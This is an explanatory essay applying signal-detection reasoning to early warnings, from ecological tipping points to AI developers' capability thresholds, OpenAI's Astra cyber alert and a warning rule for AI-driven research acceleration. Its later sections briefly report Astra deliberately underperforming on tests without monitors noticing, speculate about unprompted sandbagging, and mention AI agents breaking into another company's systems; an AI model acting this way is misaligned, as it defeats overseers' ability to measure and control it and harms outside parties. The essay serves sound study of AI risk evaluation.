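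Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how well early warnings of a tipping point work by simulating both systems that were approaching one and systems that were stable. They fitted two models to a series of measurements. In the stable model, a constant force pulls the system back to its normal level after each disturbance, while in the other, the pull weakens steadily as the system approaches the tipping point.

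They then generated 500 artificial series from each fitted model and gave every series a warning score. One such score was the strength of the upward trend in variance. Another was how much better the deteriorating model fitted than the stable one when both were refitted to the artificial series. The 500 scores from the stable model form the noise distribution, and the 500 from the deteriorating model form the signal distribution. Sliding a threshold across the two distributions gives an ROC curve.

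Boettiger and Hastings did this for three data sets. The table shows the share of approaching collapses that each score caught with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| Data | Measurements | Rising variance | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core, before a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

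Rising variance was almost useless for the water fleas and the ice core, since guessing would also catch 5 per cent of collapses. Using it to catch 90 per cent would mean accepting false alarm rates of 81 per cent for the water fleas and 93 per cent for the ice core. Researchers had cited both data sets as examples of early warning signals.

The model comparison did much better, partly because the artificial series used to test it came from the same two models that it compares. Boettiger and Hastings call their analysis a best case. Even the perfect score for the ice core, with no misses in 500 runs, is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.6 per cent by the rule of three.

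The simulated hit rate also applies only to the kind of collapse in the model. *Early warning signals*, a review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), describes collapses that come without the usual signs. In one model of an overhunted prey species, variance falls as extinction approaches. In another model, of a grazed population, variance and autocorrelation both rise although there is no tipping point. If only 60 per cent of real collapses were of the simulated kind and the rest looked like noise, the 61 per cent hit rate in the table would fall to 39 per cent.

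Simulation doesn't supply a base rate either. Boettiger and Hastings generated equal numbers of artificial series that were and weren't heading for collapse, so they set the base rate themselves. There is no theory of war comparable to the ecologists' equations for populations, so a simulated hit rate for surprise attacks would mostly reflect the simulation author's assumptions.

### The bias from studying only collapses

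Without a simulation, the obvious way to test a warning sign is to check whether it appeared before past collapses. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this can make a sign look better than it is. The fallacy in the title led the California Supreme Court to reverse a conviction in 1968, in a case where the prosecution had argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that someone who matches is innocent.

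Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 populations still collapsed by chance. They found that rising variance and autocorrelation, which are used as warning signs of a tipping point, were more common just before these collapses than in the full set of simulations.

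Selecting only the populations that collapsed produced this pattern. A population that drifts below its normal level usually recovers, so one that reaches the threshold has generally fallen quickly through several bad steps in a row. Those steps lie far from the normal level, which raises the variance, and close to one another, which raises the autocorrelation. A researcher who studied only the 266 collapses would conclude that conditions had been deteriorating.

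Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signs should not count as hits even though they came before real collapses, because a strong pull back towards normal still made collapse unlikely when the forecast would have been made. The model comparison showed no such bias in the 266 cases, though they warn that it may not always avoid it. Experiments with several identical tanks or lakes avoid the problem because the researcher keeps the survivors in the sample.

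Histories of surprise attack select their cases by outcome, covering crises that ended in an attack. An analyst who reads only about wars will find troop movements and angry speeches before nearly all of them, and may infer that events led steadily to war even where the final decision was partly chance. To learn how well an indicator predicts war, the analyst also needs records of crises in which the troops moved and then went home.

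## How AI developers decide that a danger threshold has been reached

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have each published a list of abilities that would make an AI model dangerous, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Most of these dangers have never occurred. Each company has also described what it will do once a model has such an ability. Both call the point at which a model counts as having the ability a capability threshold.

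An alert that a model has reached a danger threshold is a claim about what the model can do now. Issuing the alert doesn't change whether the claim is true, just as a warning in 2002 couldn't change whether Iraq had weapons. But the claim is hard to check, because nobody can give the model to would-be attackers and wait to see whether they succeed.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold.

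In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is rated Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering work itself when connected to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

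OpenAI runs automated tests on all its new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, and sets an "indicative" score for each test in advance. If a model scores above that level, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can ask outside experts to study it more closely. The group then reaches a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The published process therefore sets cut-offs for individual tests but leaves the criterion for the alert itself to the judgement of the people who decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted in April 2025, points out that the framework also omits the details of the tests.

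Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. In a list reproduced in the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says version 3.0, released in February 2026, abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, includes a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports with outside review.

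| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model reaches High or Critical in one of three areas | A model can help people make known weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2), or AI greatly speeds up research |
| Evidence | Automated tests, then expert studies | Model tests, risk assessments and expected progress |
| Criterion | Committee's judgement, then leadership's decision | The company's own determination |
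| Action | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | At first, a pause if safeguards were not ready; now mainly published risk assessments and plans |

The definitions of the events also change. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Anyone who later scores Anthropic's alerts will have to judge each model by the definition in force at the time or apply one definition to all of them.

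### What "cannot rule out" means as a criterion

Developers often announce that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. This standard leads to many more alerts than requiring them to show that the ability exists.

Suppose a company's tests work as well as the example detector (d′ = 2), and one new model in ten has the dangerous ability. The company could raise an alert whenever the probability that a model has the ability is at least 5 per cent, which is one way to read "cannot rule out". It could instead wait until the probability is above 50 per cent, or until it is at least 90 per cent.

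| Alert when the probability is at least | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ("cannot rule out") | 0.92 | 0.27 | 28% |
| 50% ("probably") | 0.46 | 0.02 | 74% |
| 90% ("shown") | 0.12 | 0.0007 | 95% |

A company that waits for near-certainty before alerting would miss almost nine in ten dangerous models. Alerting whenever it can't rule out danger would reduce that to fewer than one in ten, but nearly three-quarters of its alerts would be false.

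Poor evidence also affects the two standards in opposite ways. If the tests got worse and d′ fell to 1, the "cannot rule out" rule would raise false alarms on 60 per cent of harmless models, up from 27, while the "shown" rule would almost never raise an alert, because a bad test can't establish that a model is either safe or dangerous. The first rule therefore gives a company good reason to improve its tests, since better tests would free more of its models from restrictions. Under the second rule, a company can avoid alerts by testing less thoroughly.

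Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so a company that says it "cannot rule out" one must have in mind some probability below which it would stop worrying. The phrase doesn't state that probability. One company might mean 5 per cent and another 0.1 per cent. The first threshold implies that missing a real danger is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and the second implies that it is 999 times as bad.

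### OpenAI's cyber alerts

OpenAI's warnings about cybersecurity became steadily firmer over about nine months. On a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. In December, Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it treated the model as High as a precaution.

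The next alert concerned Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which Astra could take actions.

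On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which the company had previously said only that it could not rule out. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, and Astra again did much better than the previous model. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system.

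These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and the published examples come from browser software and one operating system, so even the firmer alert was partly an inference. That is reasonable, since testing a model on every critical system would take a long time and might do damage.

OpenAI later concluded that the August alert was a hit. This only weakly supports the criterion, because the same company made both judgments and we can't tell from one hit how often the criterion would raise false alarms.

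The 2025 framework seems to prescribe a halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. After the alert, OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest. One defence is that on 7 August the company only suspected that Astra was Critical, and it had written the safeguards by the time it was sure. Another reading is that OpenAI chose a milder response because a halt was too drastic a response to a statement as weak as "cannot rule out".

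OpenAI now uses a similar burden of proof inside its own systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page staff when a model seems to have broken through an important security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that each model must pass to move from research to internal use and from there to the public, so missing evidence stops a model from advancing.

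### Anthropic's different wording

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September 2026, treats the CB-1 threshold for known weapons as reached and the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons as not reached. The CB-1 wording resembles OpenAI's precautionary wording, but "not reached" is harder to interpret. If Anthropic applies the "cannot rule out" standard to both thresholds, it must believe it can rule out that the model has reached CB-2. If it requires stronger evidence for CB-2, "not reached" may only mean that the evidence falls short. These readings could imply very different probabilities that the model can help make a new weapon.

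In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for faster AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under a "cannot rule out" rule, enough uncertainty would have been a reason for an alert. The next day Anthropic told the US financial regulator in a filing that the company had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. But a scorer would have to record them separately, as no alert about the present and an alert about the future.

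Developers may also delay a model without having decided that a danger threshold has been reached. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. Scoring every pause as an alert would therefore include precautions that were not tied to a particular threshold.

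### Was the 2025 biology alert false?

In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. Axios later wrote that it "did indeed rate 'high'", as if OpenAI had established that it had reached that level.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, seems at first to show that this was a false alarm. The researchers asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

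These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had little more than a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

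A likelihood ratio better measures how much the trial should change someone's mind. The observed counts are about two and a half times as probable if the models make no difference as they are if the models double the completion rate. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now lower the chance of a doubling from 50 per cent to a little under 30 per cent, which is a real change but far from ruling it out.

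Hong and colleagues also estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made success less likely or more than twice as likely. The estimate wasn't planned before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned result. Still, modest help at each step can produce a larger effect over a whole project. If a project had three independent steps and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, it would make success at all three 2.7 times as likely. The completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but nine completions in all are too few to rule it out.

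The trial also measured something different from what OpenAI's threshold describes. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while the participants without models in the trial had the internet of 2025. If online help improved between those years, the trial would understate the models' benefit over the 2021 tools. Hong and colleagues studied mid-2025 models as a group, whereas the alert was about one product. Novices in a trial also have limited time, while an attacker might keep trying for months.

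Even with perfect data, the word "meaningful" would remain undefined. On this evidence, a scorer who requires meaningful help to at least double a novice's chances would probably call the alert false, while one who accepts a factor of 1.4 might call it a hit. OpenAI would have needed to define "meaningful" numerically before the trial for the result to count clearly for or against the alert.

The alert may have been sensible even if it was false. If the evidence in July 2025 supported a 20 per cent chance that the model had reached the High threshold, the precaution was right as long as a miss was more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

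### What developers would have to record

In its framework, OpenAI promises tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alerts and few misses. Yet none of its announcements about Astra from August and September 2026 gives the precision, recall or false alarm rate for its Critical threshold. Calculating them would require an independent way to find out which models really had the ability that the threshold describes.

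OpenAI publishes a hit rate for one of its safeguards but not a false-alarm rate. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI also warns that the safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work but doesn't say how often, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from a greater readiness to refuse.

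To make the accuracy of its threshold decisions measurable, a developer would need to record the test scores, the estimated probability that the model has the ability, the wording of the threshold, and whether the company gave an alert. It would need to do this for every model and every threshold before announcing a decision. People outside the company would then have to determine whether each model has the ability by using a stronger test, such as a large laboratory trial or a long supervised attack exercise. They would have to test the models the company had cleared as well as those it had flagged, because otherwise they would find no misses and the hit rate would look perfect.

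A developer can store an AI model and test it again later, which is an advantage over trying to learn from wars. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use it. If testers in 2027 got a 2025 model to do something its developer had thought impossible, they would have found a miss that had harmed no one.

The sample would still be small. If testers went back to 30 cleared models and found the dangerous ability in none of them, the true share of misses among cleared models could still be as high as 10 per cent by the rule of three. Models from the same company also share data and methods, so 30 of them provide less evidence than 30 independent cases. Pooling results from several companies would help only if the companies used the same thresholds.

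Retesting may also fail if a model hides what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, it was able to do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than the previous model. But a model that underperformed on purpose without being instructed to would move the signal distribution towards the noise, much as an army does when it conceals its preparations, and later tests might miss its capabilities too.

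### The case for and against low criteria

A low criterion seems right when a miss could kill thousands of people. It also compensates for a known bias in tests, which understate a model's abilities more often than they overstate them.

False alarms about AI models also tend to be temporary. Between August and November 2025, the best score on OpenAI's hacking exercises nearly tripled. If progress continues at anything like that pace, a model wrongly labeled High may soon have a successor that warrants the label. The company then applies safeguards a few months before it needs them, which gives its staff some practice. This argument is weaker for Critical thresholds, where the response is more disruptive, and it would fail if progress stalled.

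Even so, the burden is not trivial. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The Astra alert accounts for only part of that delay, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The safeguards also interrupt the work of some users, including defenders trying to repair the flaws that attackers would exploit.

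A low criterion can also make an alert uninformative. If a company treats every new frontier model as High, the label no longer helps anyone tell these models apart, and only the next level, Critical, can do so. This is tolerable as long as the safeguards for High are practical to apply to every model, but the company could then require them for all new models and focus its testing on Critical.

Competition puts more pressure on the criterion. A company that stops whenever it can't rule out danger may fall behind one that waits for proof, which gives it a reason to weaken its promises. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, complained that the company was making safety decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. It proposed shared thresholds, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside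 other tests. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

A common scale would make it much harder for two companies to mean different things by the same alert. But perplexity measures general ability, and OpenAI has not shown how well it separates models that can mount a serious cyberattack from those that can't. Perplexity would probably work better for deciding which models need close testing than for triggering the alert.

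Each response needs its own threshold, as a watch and a full alert do. A month of needless monitoring does much less harm than missing a dangerous model, so a company may be justified in starting to monitor when it "cannot rule out" danger. Before a year-long halt, it should have to state how probable it thinks the danger is.

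## A worked warning rule for a speed-up in AI research

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If this help doubled the pace of AI research for a year, governments would have half as long to prepare for each new ability. Nobody has confirmed such a doubling. The rule in this section for warning of one uses real indicators, but its thresholds, hit rate and false alarm rate are assumptions.

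### Defining the event

"Recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI speeding up its own development, is too vague to score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for systems that improve themselves with no human help. The event has already happened by the first definition and may be years away by the last. New terms have not helped much. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveyed publications from 1965 onwards and found that most terms appeared only once.

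The office needs a measurable quantity to score the event. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to train a model to a given level of ability. It cites one estimate that the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. At twice that pace, it would fall to a ninth each year.

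The event is four consecutive quarters in which algorithmic efficiency at a leading developer grows at least twice as fast as it would have with the same staff and computers but only the AI tools of early 2025. Early 2025 is a convenient baseline because studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster.

The scorer has to use the same method throughout. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold and tenfold growth in efficiency a year, based on different parts of the training process. On the logarithmic scale that matters here, tenfold growth is 2.1 times as fast as threefold (ln 10/ln 3), so a scorer who switched from the threefold estimate to the tenfold one would record a doubling in the growth rate even if it hadn't changed.

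AI also has to be the cause of the speed-up. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research could speed up for those reasons alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which rapid progress doesn't require self-amplification, which can also begin before any acceleration is visible. The best test would be for a company to give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and an older one to the rest. Outside auditors would also need the company's records of training runs, staff and research spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish much of this, but few of the figures are public, so nobody outside the companies could confirm the event today.

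### The unit and the lead time

The office checks its indicators every quarter and scores itself by the year. If any of the four checks in 2026 meets the rule, 2026 counts as an alert that a doubling will begin between July 2027 and June 2028. Leaders would have at least six months' notice, assumed here to be enough time to place inspectors in the companies and prepare emergency powers. A doubling that began in June 2028 would need another year to count as sustained, so the office might not know until mid-2029 whether its alert was right.

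The rule below has an assumed false alarm rate of 10 per cent a year, or about 2.6 per cent a quarter if the quarters are independent.

### Indicators inside the companies

The most direct indicator is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". Anthropic put it at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, based on ratings by its own models.

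Claude's share of the work has to be converted into a speed-up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, so the office sets the threshold for the index at 50 per cent. This threshold is rough because AI could also speed up the people doing the remaining work, or run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

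In April 2026, Anthropic's staff also estimated that Claude speeds them up about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Even a real fourfold gain in researchers' output would probably not double the pace of research. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the rest is computing. If spending shares reflect how useful each input is, quadrupling researchers' output would multiply total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Doubling total effort would take an eightfold gain, so the office uses eightfold as its threshold.

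The effect of a one-off rise in effort on the pace of growth also fades. Suppose that research effort triples every year and each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to efficiency, which produces the threefold yearly growth above. If effort suddenly doubled and then went on tripling each year, efficiency would rise fivefold in the first year, short of the ninefold rise that the event requires. If effort instead jumped 1.6-fold, efficiency would rise 4.2-fold, or about 1.3 times the normal pace. AI's contribution would have to keep growing to sustain a doubled pace.

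The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 statement that the share of research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI uses AI more, but it doesn't measure how much its research has sped up. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that results on OpenAI's own research tasks had been flat in 2026. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The office will count this indicator as present when agents complete 80 per cent of the successful tasks of this length without human intervention.

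### Public measures of AI progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year.

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would raise this slope by less than half, because growth in computation also contributes to it. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, multiplying training computation by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points, and they treat better algorithms as equivalent to more computation. Threefold algorithmic progress each year therefore adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points a year. Computation growing four- or fivefold a year adds another 9 or 10, which brings the total close to the observed slope. If the rate of algorithmic progress doubled, efficiency would grow ninefold a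 year, and the slope would rise from about 16 to 23 points a year. The office therefore looks for a slope at least 40 per cent steeper than the earlier trend.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that METR could put Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least" 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A correction in March 2026 had already cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of four months, a 20 per cent cut equals about six weeks of progress, so the limit on the tasks matters more than the correction.

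The office should record the time horizon as missing. If it recorded the indicator as absent, it would lower its estimated odds of a speed-up just because METR had run out of hard tasks.

Both public measures also lag, because they are based on tests of models that research has already produced. So they can warn of a doubling only if the pace rises gradually beforehand.

| Group | Indicator | Latest value | Assumed threshold | Met? |
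|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | R&D Automation Index | 26% | 50% | No |
| Anthropic | Speed-up estimated by staff | About 4 times | 8 times | No |
| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour tasks done without human help | Under 50% | 80% | No |
| Public tests | Slope of Epoch's index | About 16 points a year | 40% above earlier trend | No |
| Public tests | Growth of METR's time horizon | Too long to measure | 40% above earlier trend | Missing |

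Anyone who sets thresholds after seeing the values can choose whether the rule triggers a warning. A threshold of 25 per cent for Anthropic's index looks as natural as one of 50, and the company passed 25 in August. The office should therefore fix its thresholds before it sees the next values.

### Evidence against a doubling so far

In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. In September it reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Its November filing with the US financial regulator was a forecast about future models, so it doesn't confirm that the event has happened.

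Cunningham and colleagues looked for a different event, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if staff and computing power stop growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. This loop sustains itself only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the extra effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms.

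They put the first number at about 1 and the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on Epoch's index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. By this estimate the loop is still too weak, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

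The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is not very reassuring. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort grows threefold, the first number is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 per cent, below 9. But if the fourfold gain applies only to researchers' own work, each point adds only about 3 per cent to total effort. In METR's note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The evidence so far favours no doubling, but doesn't show that one is far away.

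### Shared sources and past alerts

The Automation Index, the staff survey and the September finding of no doubling all come from Anthropic, so a flaw in how the company measures its research could affect all three. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues uses the staff survey and Epoch's index, so it isn't an independent check on either. Epoch and METR are separate organisations, but they test many of the same models, and a strong new model raises both measures.

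The office therefore sorts its indicators into the three groups in the table to limit double counting from correlated indicators. A group counts as present if any indicator in it meets its threshold, and the office issues an alert when at least two groups are present.

The acceleration of 2024 shows how this grouping can prevent a false alarm. Epoch found that the best score on its index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but its doubling time since 2024 was 89 days according to METR's figures from January 2026, and about four months according to later estimates. Both public indicators would have met their thresholds. Yet studies in early 2025 found no clear gain in productivity from AI, and an influential one found that it slowed experienced programmers down. AI is therefore unlikely to have doubled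 the pace of research. New methods of training models to reason step by step are a more plausible cause of the acceleration.

An office that required any two of the five indicators would have raised a false alarm. Under the group rule, the two public indicators count once, so the office would have issued no warning unless one of the company groups was also present. Nobody can properly check whether one was, because the values of Anthropic's index given above cover only six months of 2026.

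If 2023, 2024 and 2025 count as years without the event, the public group raised one false alarm in three years. Its underlying false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The company groups have even less history. No group has a measured hit rate, because the event has never happened.

### From an alert to an action

Suppose each group is present in 57 per cent of the years when a doubling is coming and in 20 per cent of other years, independently of the other groups. The two-of-three rule then has a hit rate of about 0.6 and a false alarm rate of about 0.1 a year. An alert multiplies the odds of a doubling by 6, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If the three groups were always present or absent together, an alert would multiply the odds by less than 3.

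The prior, meaning the probability before the indicators are seen, is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether growth in effective compute, which combines computation and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an outstanding record, gave it 8 per cent. Spread over four years, these are about 5 and 2 per cent a year. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That is roughly 30 per cent a year. Neither forecast is about a doubling as defined here, but they suggest trying priors of 1, 10 and 30 per cent.

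The government can prepare three responses of increasing cost:

- **Monitoring** means quarterly reports from the companies and a team of auditors on call. If failing to monitor before a doubling is 99 times as bad as monitoring needlessly, the government should start above a probability of 1 per cent.
- **Inspection** means placing outside inspectors in the companies and tightening security. With a cost ratio of 4, it should start above 20 per cent.
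- **Limits** mean temporary restrictions on the largest training runs. With a cost ratio of 1, they should start above 50 per cent.

| Prior | After a year without an alert | After an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4%: no special action | 6%: monitoring |
| 10% | 5%: monitoring | 40%: inspection |
| 30% | 16%: monitoring | 72%: limits |

The alert changes the recommended action in every row, but the prior still matters a great deal. An official who starts with a prior of 1 per cent and sees an alert should be less worried than one who starts at 30 per cent and sees none.

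The advice after an alert stays the same as long as the alert multiplies the odds by at least about 2.4. With a hit rate of 0.6, the false alarm rate could be as high as 0.25. The advice after silence depends more on the exact rates. Without a warning system, an official with a 30 per cent prior should inspect the companies. A silent year lowers the probability to 16 per cent, and the recommended response drops to monitoring. That reduction is justified only if the hit rate is above about 0.48, and nobody has measured the hit rate. Until someone does, the government should be more willing to step up its response after an alert than to relax it after a quiet year.

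### Whether a fire alarm for AI is possible

The best-known argument against such a rule comes from Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that before human-level AI arrived, there would be no sign that everyone recognised as a reason to act. The same reasoning could apply to a speed-up in AI research.

Yudkowsky also thinks that AI will look much the same to most people until very shortly before it reaches human level. He gives two examples of inventors who misjudged how close they were. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. People had also said "fifty years" when the event really was decades away, so the forecast didn't help anyone predict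 the date. With AI, Yudkowsky argues, people will be able to dismiss every impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked, and there are no "thousand Earths" on which to count how often a given result came shortly before human-level AI.

In signal detection terms, the signal and noise distributions almost coincide, so H is nearly equal to F at any alarm threshold. A reader's comment on the essay gives an extreme case. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If breakthroughs arrive like this, no indicator can warn of them.

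If the rule's H and F were both 0.1, an alert would leave a 10 per cent prior unchanged. By the thresholds above, the government should then start monitoring at once, because no later alert would change that probability. This fits Yudkowsky's conclusion that people should begin work on AI safety without waiting for a clearer sign.

Yudkowsky's examples don't establish that H equals F. He chose inventions that surprised their inventors, and a fair sample would also include technologies that people saw coming. The examples also concern people's opinions, which might have been less informative than measurements such as how far the Wrights' gliders flew. Yudkowsky says that Fermi could see how to build the reactor three months before he built it, while outsiders could not. This suggests that H may exceed F for people with access to a company's internal data, but only shortly before the event,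 so the rule's six-month lead time may be too long.

Yudkowsky also argues that people who see signs of a fire stay put because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone who hears it knows that it is acceptable to leave. He cites a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, but only 10 per cent did so when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

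If the students all had the same evidence and only their willingness to act changed, the actors raised the criterion by about two standard deviations. Such embarrassment would lower both H and F without changing d′. But students who stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam, so the actors may also have changed what the students believed.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to act but rejects the idea that they need a fire alarm, because people often ignore real alarms and have acted on other dangers without any single decisive sign. For example, concern about ozone damage began with small groups of scientists and led to national bans on some of the chemicals responsible after a scientific report in 1976. She expects evidence and concern about AI to build up in the same uneven way.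 She also notes that the smoke in the experiment did not come from a fire, so the groups may have judged the danger better than the individuals did.

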